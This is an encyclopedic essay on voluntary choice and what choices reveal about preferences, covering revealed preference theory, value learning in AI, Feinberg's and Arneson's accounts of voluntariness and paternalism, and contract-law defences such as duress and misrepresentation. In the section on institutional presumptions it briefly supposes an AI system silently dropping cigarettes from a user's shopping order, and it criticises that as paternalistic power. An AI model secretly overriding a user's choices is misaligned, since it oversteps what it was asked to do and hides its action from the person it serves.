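# Voluntary choice and the limits of inferring human values from what people choose

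## How law, economics and machine learning read choices

A choice is voluntary when a person makes it without coercion, with knowledge of the relevant facts, in a fit state of mind and after consideration. Few choices fully meet all four conditions, so voluntariness comes in degrees. Judges, economists and engineers nevertheless treat ordinary choices as evidence of what people want. Judges hold people to the contracts they sign, economists value goods and policies by what people buy, and engineers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on records of what people do. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much one can infer from a choice, and the question is hardest to settle for people whose choices conflict with each other.

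A smoker pays a neighbour on Sunday to remove every cigarette from his house so that he will have none on Monday. On Monday he walks to the shop and buys a packet. An observer trying to infer what he wants could rely on Monday's choice, because it is more recent and he made it with the cigarettes in front of him, or on Sunday's, because he had time to think and no craving. He may also have learned something overnight, or he may never have minded smoking and paid the neighbour to please his wife. The two payments do not show which explanation is right, since both cost him money and nobody forced him to make either.

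When a man chooses to buy a packet of cigarettes, people usually infer that he preferred it to going without, and from that preference they infer that it is good for him. Either inference can fail without the other. If he bought the packet by reflex while thinking about something else, his choice is poor evidence of a preference. If he wanted it badly but will be worse off for smoking it, his preference is real but conflicts with his interest, meaning what is in fact good for him.

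A judge needs to know little beyond the choice itself. If the smoker had signed a contract with the neighbour on Sunday and another with the tobacconist on Monday, a court would ordinarily enforce both, provided he agreed to each freely, and would not ask which served him better. Welfare economists, who assess policies by how well off they leave people, infer people's interests from their choices. They normally count a voluntary trade as a gain to both sides, so they would say the smoker gained on both days, even though by Monday evening he has cigarettes in the house as before and has paid two people. Engineers who work on value learning, the estimation of what people want from data about them, aim to infer only preferences. They fit a numerical score to the smoker's behaviour and treat the score as his preferences. But once their system acts on that score for his benefit, for example by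 ordering his groceries, they too are assuming that what he prefers is in his interest.

### Revealed preference and the test of consistency

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* traces versions of the idea to the early Austrian economists and to Jevons, Fisher and Fetter. Its modern form comes from Paul Samuelson, who complained in a 1938 article in *Economica* that even the newest theory of the consumer "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". Earlier economists had explained purchases by the pleasure that goods give, which nobody could measure. Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and leave out mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, though most economists did not follow him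 that far. Moscati (2019) argues in *Not a behaviorist* that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson himself kept the concept of utility, as a ranking without measurable amounts.

What economists did keep is a test of whether a person's choices hang together. In its simplest version, the weak axiom, someone who picks one thing when another is available must not elsewhere pick the other and turn down the first. The generalised axiom extends the ban to longer chains. Suppose a shopper has ten pounds a week for one treat:

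| Week | Concert ticket | Meal | Book | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | £9 | £14 | the ticket |
| 2 | £14 | £10 | £9 | the meal |
| 3 | £9 | £14 | £10 | the book |

No two weeks contradict each other directly, because she never chooses between the same two treats twice. Together, though, her purchases imply that she prefers the ticket to the meal, the meal to the book, and the book to the ticket. Indifference does not explain this, because each week she passed up a treat that would have left her with a pound to spare.

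The observer ranks basket A at least as high as basket B if B cost no more than A on the day the person bought A, and strictly higher if B cost less. The generalised axiom rules out any chain of baskets in which each ranks at least as high as the next and the last ranks strictly above the first. One argument that such loops are irrational is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. A dealer can trade her round the loop indefinitely, taking ten cents each time. The smoker who pays to get rid of his cigarettes and then pays to get some back has gone round a shorter loop once.

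In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that the axiom captures everything that utility maximisation implies about purchases of this kind. If a record contains no forbidden loop, then some utility function, a score that rises as the person gets more of every good, fits all of it: each basket the person bought scores at least as high as any other basket the person could have afforded. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that shows how to build the score. For every purchase $t$, with prices $p^t$ and basket $x^t$, one looks for a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

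$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

Here $u^t$ is the score of the basket the person bought and $\lambda^t$ converts money into score. Under the inequality, the score of any other basket can exceed $u^t$ by at most the extra money that basket would have cost, converted into score. Such numbers exist exactly when the record has no forbidden loop, and a computer can find them easily. Without the requirement that more is better, a constant score, meaning complete indifference, would fit any record.

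An addict can pass this test perfectly. Suppose a man buys one packet of cigarettes a day, whatever the price, and spends the rest of his money on food. His daily baskets differ only in how much food they hold, so at any prices one basket costs more than another exactly when it holds more food. The observer's ranking therefore runs from most food to least and cannot loop. By Afriat's theorem, he buys as if he were maximising a utility function. A contented smoker who had weighed the risks, a smoker who had never heard of them, and one who tries to quit every January and fails the same day would all have identical records if they bought the same things, even though their interests may differ a great deal.

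The man who has stopped trying to quit does better on the test than the man from Sunday and Monday. His choices are consistent, while the other man's contradict each other if the observer treats both as choices about cigarettes on Monday.

### Sen's objection and the economists' reply

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection to the inference in *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that people do not always pursue their own interest, and he distinguished two ways they depart from it. If a person acts to stop torture because knowing about it makes him sick, Sen calls that sympathy, since the person's own welfare is at stake. If he feels no worse off but acts because he thinks torture is wrong, Sen calls it commitment. Commitment, in a phrase that *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". The Sunday payment could be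 a commitment in this sense. If the smoker paid the neighbour because he had promised his daughter, an observer would be wrong to conclude from the payment that he expects to enjoy a Monday without cigarettes.

Social rules cause the same problem, and they can also make choices fail the consistency test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Her taste for apples is the same in both cases, yet she picks "no fruit" over the apple from one menu (the set of options open to her) and the apple over "no fruit" from a slightly larger one, which violates the weak axiom. Another visitor is willing to stay for tea but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about the host from the offer. Habit also affects choices. People's tastes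 in food depend partly on what they are used to eating, so a purchase may reflect past meals more than any weighing of the current options.

An economist can treat the guest's choices as consistent by describing her options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "an apple beside an orange" count as different things. This is reasonable, but the observer then has to know about manners before knowing what the options were, and a record of choices doesn't show them. Without some limit on how finely options are described, it also becomes impossible to fail the test, because any loop disappears if every option differs from every other.

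The more radical reply is that revealed preference only describes choices and was never meant to explain them. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that "standard economics does not address mental processes", and the game theorist Ken Binmore likewise denies that preferences cause choices. On this view, saying that the smoker preferred the packet on Monday only summarises what he did, and Sen's question about his motives falls outside economics.

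This answers Sen as far as prediction goes. But if "he preferred it" only means "he chose it", it gives no reason to think the packet served his interest. An economist who wants to call Monday's sale a gain must mean something more by preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman therefore rejects defining preference as choice or welfare as satisfied preference, but he defends much of how economists use preferences to predict and explain.

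Economists can take the more moderate position that satisfied preferences are evidence of welfare, without saying that welfare consists in them. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* relies on this distinction. The evidence varies in strength and tends to be weak when choosing is itself painful or pleasant. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) point out that the standard method runs into fundamental difficulties when guilt, pride or anxiety about a choice affects the person's welfare. A smoker who lights up on Monday while still remembering Sunday's resolution to quit is a fair example.

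Sen's own remedy was to give up the single ranking. A person may rank smoking above abstaining and also rank the rankings, wishing that the one he acts on were different. Sen called this ranking of rankings a metaranking, and a preference about which preferences to have or act on is a meta-preference. An observer can then describe the smoker without calling his choice on either day a mistake. But it is hard to find out what someone's meta-preferences are, since the obvious evidence for them is more choices.

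### Teaching a machine what people want

Value learning covers any method by which an AI system uses data about people to estimate what they want. The data may be purchases, routes driven, clicks or contracts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and engineers fit a scoring function to their choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace such methods to rational choice theory and the revealed preference tradition. They find that many papers on recommender systems likewise assume that the item a person is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding.

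The assumption is widespread and seldom stated. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79 per cent never define or describe values, 82 per cent use preferences as a proxy for them, and 87 per cent use some form of utility maximisation. The sample favours papers about preferences because the reviewers drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which are about training on human preferences or feedback. The reviewers also agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defines values at all. Even with a generous allowance for the sampling and the disagreement, few of these researchers say what the preferences are supposed to be evidence of.

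A reward function represents what a person wants as a numerical score, in the standard formal treatment by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A system trained on it looks for the course of action with the highest expected total over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The function for chess is easy to write: one for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw. There is no equally obvious function for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. For the smoker, an engineer would have to decide whether a cigarette on Monday scores above or below going without, and the smoker's two payments support opposite answers.

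Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind a person's observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine learning researchers independently developed nearly the same mathematics, and that both begin by assuming that the person acts to maximise an expected reward. A system that merely imitates behaviour can predict that a smoker who buys a packet this Monday will buy another next Monday, whereas a reward function inferred under this assumption is meant to predict what he would want in circumstances nobody has yet observed. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers at Google Maps estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved their measure of route quality by 16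 to 24 per cent.

Drivers are good subjects for inferring values from choices, because they make similar trips often and soon learn how long each road takes. Even so, different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and this problem is much worse for people who choose against their own interest.

The two disciplines put the result to different uses. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which aims to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which aims to act in it. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which economists inferred Danish motorists' preferences from their behaviour under a very high tax on new cars. The economists then calculated that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax would leave most citizens better off, while raising revenue and cutting emissions. "Better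 off" here means having more of what their choices showed they preferred. This is probably an adequate measure of welfare for cars, but a ministry that used the same method for tobacco policy would be treating a smoker's choice to smoke as evidence that smoking is good for him.

### Why institutions presume that people choose voluntarily

Judges and economists know that people buy things they regret, but they still presume, with good reason, that adults choose voluntarily until someone shows otherwise. An adult who had to justify buying cigarettes to an official would be less free even if the official always approved. He also generally knows more than the official about his own life, such as how stressed he is, what else calms him down and how much his cough bothers him. A court that examined the buyer's state of mind in every sale would have little time for anything else, and shopkeepers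 could not rely on sales that buyers might undo by pleading weakness.

Officials who overrule people's choices make mistakes and have interests of their own. A treasury that relies partly on tobacco duty, for example, has a financial interest in people smoking, so it is not a neutral judge of whether they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers who would count only a person's important or well-considered preferences face the same difficulty, because paternalism is hard to avoid if other people decide which preferences those are.

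Of these reasons, only the chooser's better knowledge supports the inference from his choice to his interest. Respect, cost and distrust are grounds for leaving the smoker alone even when he is wrong about his own good, and a judge can act on them while believing that the cigarettes are bad for him. Engineers who borrow the presumption for value learning easily overlook this. Respect gives a system no reason to record Monday's purchase as the smoker's considered wish, because doubting that the purchase shows what is good for him does not interfere with him. The grounds for restraint apply again once the system acts on its estimate, for instance by dropping cigarettes from his shopping order without telling him. It then has the kind of power over him that people distrust in officials, and its makers may have a commercial interest in what he buys.

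The argument from better knowledge is also stronger in some cases than in others. The smoker knows his craving best, but on Sunday he may badly misjudge how strong it will be on Monday, and on Monday he may give little thought to the years ahead. For that reason, the presumption of voluntariness has always been open to rebuttal. A buyer who signed under threat, or because of a lie about what he was getting, can ask a court to release him from the contract.

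## What makes a choice fully voluntary

Threats and lies are closely related to compulsion and ignorance, the two things that Aristotle thought could make an action involuntary. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people act under compulsion when the cause lies outside them and they contribute nothing, as when a wind carries a sailor off course. They act through ignorance when they get a particular fact about their action wrong. For example, a man might kill a patient with a drink meant to save him, or spar with a sharp spear that he believes is blunted. For Aristotle, being wrong about what is right or good does not make an action involuntary, and an action done through ignorance of the facts is involuntary only if the person regrets it afterwards.

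Most threats fall short of compulsion in this sense. Aristotle discusses a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this in fair weather, but the captain moves his own limbs and does what any sensible person would do then. Aristotle calls such actions mixed and thinks them closer to voluntary than to involuntary. He also counts actions done from anger or appetite as voluntary, partly because children and animals would otherwise never act voluntarily. On his account, the smoker who walks to the shop on Monday acts voluntarily, however strong his craving. He has a narrower term, usually translated as "choice" or "deliberate choice", for what people do after deliberating rather than on the spur of the moment.

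### Feinberg's conditions

In "Legal Paternalism", a 1971 essay, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg counts a choice as fully voluntary only if the person knows all the relevant facts and is under no coercive pressure or compulsion. Neurotic compulsion, misinformation, excitement, drink and defective reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg's chapter *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* reprints the essay, and he remarks in a footnote that he uses "voluntary" for something close to Aristotle's deliberate choice.

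Feinberg needed this higher standard for a dispute about paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. He thought it preposterous for a state to look after adults as if they were children. Yet he noticed that people accept laws that seem to do this, such as those that require a prescription for dangerous medicines or refuse to recognise contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery. His solution was to make interference depend on how voluntary the choice is. In his view, the state may stop a man from harming himself if his choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or hold him back long enough to find out whether it is. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. Feinberg opposed hard paternalism, which would sometimes overrule even a fully voluntary choice for the chooser's own good.

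Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, which calls the two positions weak and strong, interprets John Stuart Mill as accepting some weak paternalism. In Mill's example, an officer may seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man hears the warning and still wants to cross, the officer should let him.

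Feinberg recast the essay in *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of his work on the moral limits of the criminal law. Grill's *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* (2010) summarises the later list: the person is competent, nobody coerces or subtly manipulates him, he is not ignorant or mistaken, and no strong emotion or time pressure distorts his judgment. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* includes mistaken reasoning and a lack of careful consideration among the defects. For a competent adult, these amount to five conditions: no coercion, no material mistake, no clouding emotion or intoxication, no faulty reasoning, and adequate deliberation.

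Feinberg puts all of these on one scale. The bottom consists of movements that are not choices at all, such as falling over when someone hits you, and mistakes so complete that the person does something quite different from what he meant, such as sprinkling arsenic on scrambled eggs thinking it is salt. Hardly any choice is fully voluntary, so he asks only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and he requires more voluntariness when the harm would be larger, more likely or harder to reverse.

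### Signing away savings

A retired bus driver has £40,000 in savings, and a friend asks him to put all of it into the friend's restaurant. Suppose he signs on Saturday night in a pub. Suppose instead that he goes home, thinks about it, and signs the same paper on Thursday.

| Condition | Saturday, in the pub | Thursday, at home |
|---|---|---|
| No coercion | The friend makes no threats | The friend makes no threats |
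| No material mistake | He believes the restaurant makes a profit | He has read the accounts and knows it loses money |
| No clouding emotion or intoxication | He has had six pints and feels very fond of everyone | He is sober and calm |
| No faulty reasoning | He reasons that a restaurant that is always full cannot fail | He works out that he will probably lose the money |
| Adequate deliberation | He takes ten minutes, because the friend wants an answer by closing time | He has had five days and a long talk with his sister |

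Suppose a man signs an agreement that will leave him poor. He signs because the friend who asked him to nursed his wife through her last illness, and he would rather lose the money than refuse. Feinberg would let him sign because the choice is voluntary. A hard paternalist might still want to stop him because he will end up poor.

The driver's choice to sign in the pub meets only one of the five conditions, and the loss would be large, probable and hard to undo, so the choice is not nearly voluntary enough. He also bought a £30 round of drinks that evening, in the same state, and that choice was voluntary enough because he had so little to lose. The standard for the investment would also be lower if the restaurant were sound, if £40,000 were a small part of what he owned, or if he could get the money back on request within a month. If he signed on Sunday morning instead, hungover, having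 glanced at the accounts and feeling awkward about what he had said the night before, his choice might be voluntary enough for investing a tenth of his savings but not all of them.

Feinberg admits that a drunk person might have done the same when sober, as this driver would have. The case for stepping in on Saturday is statistical. When someone's behaviour looks plainly self-damaging and most calm people would not do it, others may presume that it is not voluntary until they learn otherwise. Feinberg's example is a man about to chop off his hand with an axe. A policeman may stop him by force, but the man must then get a chance to convince a tribunal that he is calm, competent and free, and still wants to do it. The tribunal may judge only whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise.

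Voluntariness comes in degrees, but a tribunal has to answer yes or no. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a set of course notes on Feinberg, explains that he leaves the cut-off to policy, so one act of consent can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the surgery that will save a woman's child, on the condition that she become his mistress. Feinberg holds that her agreement is voluntary enough to defend the man against a charge of rape, but not voluntary enough for him to sue her if she breaks it.

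Grill objects to the cut-off. Suppose the driver's choice would fall just short of the bar on Tuesday and just clear it on Wednesday. The prospect of his ruin would count fully as a reason to stop him on the first day and not at all on the second, although hardly anything about him had changed. Feinberg cannot defend the cut-off as lawmakers might, by saying that every workable rule has an edge somewhere, just as a voting age of eighteen treats people born a day apart differently, because he says he is looking for valid principles and not for useful policies. In *Harm to Self* he accepts that others respect a person's sovereignty over his own life either entirely or not at all, which makes the jump hard to avoid. A view on which the reasons for stopping the driver weaken gradually as his choice becomes more voluntary would fit the case better, but it would also let a sufficiently terrible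 outcome outweigh a fully voluntary choice, which is hard paternalism.

### Rational, autonomous and beneficial choices

A choice doesn't need to be sensible, authentic, or good for the chooser in order to be voluntary, and none of these qualities is enough to make it voluntary. People often use "voluntary" loosely for choices that have one of them.

A man who hands his wallet to a gunman acts rationally but not voluntarily. To show how an irrational choice could be voluntary, Feinberg imagines a patient, Richard Roe, who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly denies that the drug is harmful, he is ignorant, and the state backs the doctor. If he says he wants it because it will harm him, most people would call the choice irrational. Feinberg presumes that such a choice is not voluntary, but if Roe could convince an impartial panel that he was calm, informed and well, the state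 would have to let him go ahead.

Roe might also say that the drug's pleasure will be worth the damage. Feinberg finds this version the most troublesome, and his account of reasonable risk shows why. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on how probable and serious the harm is, how likely the person is to get what he is after, how much that is worth to him, and whether he could get it more safely. A doctor may know more than Roe about the harm and the alternatives, but it is largely up to Roe to decide how much an hour of pleasure is worth to him. If the drug gives mild euphoria followed by a quick and painful death, however, Feinberg would again presume that something is wrong with the choice.

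"Autonomous" has several meanings in philosophy. Feinberg mostly uses it for a person's right to run his own life. Many others follow Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt calls a meta-preference about one's own desires a "second-order desire". He cares most about a person's wish for a particular desire to move him to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wishes the desire to abstain would move him. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he disowns. A choice is autonomous in this sense when the person acts on a desire that he wants to be moved by.

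A lawyer who takes the better paid of two jobs after two weeks' thought, knowing everything relevant about both, but wishes she cared less about money has made a voluntary choice that is not autonomous in Frankfurt's sense. Another woman gives £500 to a flood appeal that turns out to be a fraud. Her gift is autonomous because she is glad to be moved by generosity, but it is not fully voluntary because she was mistaken about where the money would go.

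Voluntary choices can also be very bad for the people who make them. In Grill's version of the bridge case, a calm, mature and well-informed woman who wants to live has judged the bridge safe. Onlookers who have studied its condition more thoroughly are nearly certain that it will collapse. She has made only one small miscalculation, but it will kill her. Feinberg could answer that the choice to take a fatal risk must meet such a high standard of voluntariness that even a small mistake disqualifies it. But if a mistake that small disqualifies a choice, very few dangerous choices will count as voluntary enough, and the right to make them loses most of its value.

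A choice can also be good for someone without being voluntary. Suppose the smoker gives up cigarettes only because his brother-in-law threatens to burn down his shed if he doesn't. Giving up is good for him, but he doesn't do it voluntarily. Arneson observes that someone with enough luck could have an excellent life without ever making a choice that scores high on Feinberg's scale, while an unlucky person could ruin himself through a series of highly voluntary choices. He adds that people differ in how well they choose, mostly through no fault of their own. A rule that protects every sufficiently voluntary choice therefore tends to favor good choosers, who are often better off already.

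### Arneson's objections

Arneson thinks Feinberg's conditions for voluntary choice don't matter morally as much as soft paternalism requires. Feinberg holds that nonvoluntary choices are "the genuine choices of no one at all", so stopping them does not override anybody's will. Arneson takes the companion claim to be that fully voluntary choices faithfully express a person's settled values. But someone can meet every condition and still decide, on one occasion, to act against those values. A lifelong vegetarian might think it over for a week and then eat the lamb at her son's wedding, without having changed her mind about meat.

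Feinberg can concede this with little damage to his view. In *Harm to Self* he complains that Kant respects only the rationality or humanity in a person, whereas Feinberg wants to respect people's decisions simply because they are theirs. The vegetarian has a right to eat lamb whether or not it fits her values. The concession is a bigger problem for an observer trying to learn her values from what she orders, because this order would mislead him even though nothing was wrong with how she made it.

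Arneson also argues that a choice can be a person's own without being voluntary. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A hasty and unconsidered decision scores low on Feinberg's scale.
2. Feinberg lets others stop a dangerous choice that scores low because he regards it as foreign to the person making it.
3. Some people have a settled liking for hasty decisions and dislike careful thought.
4. When such a person decides hastily he acts in character, and he may stand by the decision even if it turns out badly.
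5. So a low score does not show that a choice is foreign to the person.

Arneson describes a man who decides on impulse to race his car along a windy, foggy road. The best reply is that such a man may once have thought calmly about how to live and decided to act on impulse, and that this earlier, voluntary decision covers his later hasty ones. Grill's summary of the doctrine leaves room for this reply, since it allows people to restrain someone in a rage unless doing so conflicts with that person's own previous voluntary choice. However, Arneson's driver may never have thought about it at all. Feinberg can then only presume that most people who race in fog would not, on reflection, risk their lives for it, and that a policeman at the roadside cannot pick out the exceptions. This is a good reason to stop the car, but it rests on what the policeman does not know about the driver, whose decision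 to race may still have been his own.

This objection rests on a dilemma. If the aim is to let people run their own lives, Arneson asks, why not protect hasty choices too? Feinberg compares a person's sovereignty with a nation's, and a nation may base its policies on delusions without giving its neighbours a right to invade. If the aim is to spare people disaster, there seems to be no reason to prevent only disasters that result from nonvoluntary choices. Feinberg has a partial answer about nations, because international law does put conditions on their consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, error, fraud and the use of force can each invalidate a treaty. But those rules determine whether a nation has bound itself to others. They do not let anyone intervene to save it from its own foolish policies, which is the kind of interference Feinberg needs to justify.

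Arneson describes Feinberg's scale as combining several dimensions of the quality of a choice. This invites a further objection, which Arneson does not press. Feinberg needs an overall measure of voluntariness to determine whether a choice is voluntary enough, but the defects differ in kind, and the list provides no way to weigh drunkenness against misinformation. Suppose one borrower is nearly sober but badly misinformed, and scores 9 out of 10 for sobriety and 4 for knowledge. Another is slightly drunk and slightly misinformed, and scores 6 on both. Adding the scores makes the first borrower's choice more voluntary, by 13 to 12. Multiplying them makes the two choices equal, at 36. Judging each choice by its worst defect makes the second borrower's more voluntary.

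Feinberg could drop the single number and keep only the comparisons that nobody would dispute. The bus driver's choice on Thursday meets every condition at least as well as the one in the pub, and meets four of them better, so it is more voluntary however we weigh the conditions. Many ordinary cases are like that. For the rest, he could set a separate limit for each defect, but a person who was a little drunk, a little rushed and a little misinformed might be within every limit and still, because of all three together, be unfit to sign anything. Judges often weigh unlike factors without a formula. They can defend their verdicts in clear cases, but in close ones the verdict depends partly on the judge.

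On Feinberg's account, as Arneson sets it out, voluntariness depends on how well someone chooses now, and a person may now give up freedom that he would otherwise have later. Arneson imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. If their choice is voluntary enough, a soft paternalist has no grounds for a ban to protect their older selves. Similarly, a debt stays valid even if the borrower later thinks it unwise. Arneson notes that Feinberg's prohibition covers only the criminal law, so the state could still tax cigarettes to discourage smoking.

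A choice made at twenty can bind a man at fifty whose tastes have since changed, which may seem unfair. The usual defence is that if later regret cancelled consent, nobody could borrow, marry or make a promise that others could rely on, and that regret is easy to claim when an obligation falls due. The standard of voluntariness also gives the older man some protection, because it is higher for an arrangement he can never undo than for one he can leave after a week. For the smoker, this view seems to let Sunday's decision bind Monday's, provided that Sunday's was voluntary enough. Even then, Sunday's decision may not be the truer expression of what he wants, and the economist Thomas Schelling doubted that such a man has one authentic self.

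### From interfering to inferring

Feinberg designed his scale to decide when other people may interfere with a choice, so a choice can pass or fail his test for reasons that have little to do with what the person wants. The driver was equally drunk when he chose the £30 round and the £40,000 gift, but the round passes and the gift fails because a mistake about the gift would cost him far more. That difference makes sense in a policy on interference, but it does not make the round better evidence of his wishes.

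An involuntary choice can still reflect what a person wants. The driver's signature in the pub was far from voluntary, yet it matched what he would decide on Thursday. *Coercion, compulsion, force* retells a case of Feinberg's in which a gunman demands money from Mother Teresa, who had been planning to give it to him anyway. Courts usually cannot know what a victim was thinking, so they consider what would force an ordinary person to comply, and they would treat her as coerced. An observer who disregarded her gift for that reason would lose accurate evidence of what she wanted.

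Even a choice that meets all the conditions may not reveal a settled preference, because the person may not have one. Brännmark (2018), in *Regulating Compensatory Paternalism*, discusses a Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion to survive. She prefers to have it when she is alone with her doctor, but refuses it when the elders of her congregation are in the room. Brännmark suggests three possible explanations. The elders may intimidate her, in which case what she says in private is what she really wants. Their company may instead help her overcome a fear she wants to overcome. Or she may have no true preference and form one in answering, as people often do with hard questions they have avoided thinking about.

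He raises the same doubt about defining a person's good as what they would choose with complete information and unlimited powers of thought, a standard that some researchers also propose as a target for AI. People interpret new facts in light of what they already believe, so the order in which they learn things can change their conclusions, and full information may not lead to a single answer. Using voluntariness to find out what someone wants therefore requires a separate argument that the defects on Feinberg's list were what kept the person from choosing what they already preferred. This is plausible for the bus driver, since by Thursday he has corrected the mistakes that could have led him to sign something he did not want. The Witness, however, might be informed, sober and thoughtful on both occasions and still give two different answers.

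## Duress, ignorance and the evidence that contracts give

Judges presume that people who made an agreement made it voluntarily, rather than placing signatures on anything like Feinberg's scale. Anyone who denies this has to prove one of a few recognised defences. Bagchi (2019), in *Voluntary Obligation and Contract*, observes that evidence of agreement is enough to establish the presumption. That evidence can be weak. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, in which the sellers disclaimed responsibility for faults. The machine did not work, but an English court held her to the order because she had signed the form.

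Her private intention did not matter. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023), which proposes using law to guide AI, cites a 1914 American judgment under which the court looks at what the parties said and did, unless there was fraud or incapacity. The rule protects the other party, who cannot know what she privately intended. A seller who has shipped a machine is relying on the buyer's promise to pay for it, whereas nobody else relies on a vow, which the law does not enforce.

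### Six ways to deny consent

A person can escape a contract on grounds of duress if the other side made a wrongful threat that left no reasonable alternative to agreeing. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), an Australian company director signed a deed buying out a colleague who had threatened to have him murdered. The director also had sound business reasons to sign. The Privy Council in London still released him, holding that the threats needed only to be one of his reasons and that the colleague had to prove they had made no difference.

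Undue influence is the abuse of someone's trust. If a claimant shows that she relied on the other party's guidance and that the transaction is hard to explain in any ordinary way, the other party must prove that she decided freely. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman gave about £7,000 to a religious sisterhood while living under a rule against seeking outside advice without permission. She could have recovered what was left of the money if she had asked for it promptly after leaving, but she waited about six years, and two of the three judges treated the delay as acceptance of the gift.

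To prove misrepresentation, a claimant must show that the other side made a false statement of fact that helped to persuade him. The buyer in *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881) agreed to take over a solicitor's house and practice after the solicitor exaggerated what the practice earned. He could have discovered the truth from papers the solicitor offered him, but he didn't look at them. The Court of Appeal still let him withdraw, so the law treats someone who fails to check a false statement more favourably than a café owner who fails to read a form.

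Mistake is a much narrower defence when nobody lied. Usually both sides must have shared a false assumption so basic that the exchange was not the one they thought they were making. The standard American example is *Sherwood v Walker* (1887), in which a breeder sold a cow for about $80 because he and the buyer both thought she was barren. She was pregnant and worth at least $750, and the Michigan court let him keep her. If only one party is mistaken, and the other neither caused the mistake nor knew about it, the contract normally stands.

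Incapacity covers children, some very drunk people and some people with mental illnesses. The traditional test is whether the person could understand the transaction. New York's highest court went further in *Ortelere v Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969). Grace Ortelere, a teacher on leave because of a psychosis, chose the largest monthly pension, which would leave her husband nothing when she died. She died within two months. She had sent the board eight well-informed questions, so she evidently understood the scheme. The court held that her illness might still have prevented her from acting reasonably, and that her choice might be set aside if the board had reason to know of the illness. A dissenting judge thought she had chosen sensibly, because the couple needed the income.

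Unconscionability combines a defect in the bargaining with a defect in the terms. In *Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a woman raising seven children on $218 a month bought household goods on instalments from a shop in Washington. An obscure clause let the shop keep a claim on everything she had bought there until she had paid for all of it. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the shop tried to take it all back. The appeals court said a judge may refuse to enforce a contract if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other, and it sent the case back for a decision on the facts.

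These doctrines are weaker evidence of what people want than they may seem. Barton won although he might have signed without the threats, and the café owner lost although she probably never wanted the clause. An unchallenged contract is not much better evidence of consent, because a person with a good defence may not know about it or may have too little at stake to hire a lawyer.

### What a choice under threat reveals

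A man facing a gunman can lose the £60 in his wallet and live, or keep the money and die. When he hands the wallet over, he shows that he prefers the first option. His choice doesn't show how either option compares with keeping both his money and his life, because the gunman has taken that option away. Nor does it show that he wanted to face these two options. To learn that, an observer would need to see him choose between sets of options, for example whether he takes a longer way home to avoid the gunman's street.

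The choice under threat is therefore good evidence, but about very little. A system that recorded only a payment of £60 to a stranger might wrongly infer that the man was generous, because it left the gun out of its description of his options.

Philosophers usually judge whether a proposal is coercive by comparing it with a baseline. Robert Nozick's "Coercion" (1969) uses the normal or expected course of events. A threat makes refusing worse than this baseline, while an offer makes accepting better than it. But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggests using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes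 the owner's proposal a threat.

Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), drew on court decisions to argue that coercion should be judged against a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal coerces someone only if it leaves them no acceptable alternative and the proposer threatens to do something he has no right to do. A surgeon who asks the usual fee for a life-saving operation leaves the patient no acceptable alternative, but doesn't coerce them unless the surgeon already owed them the operation.

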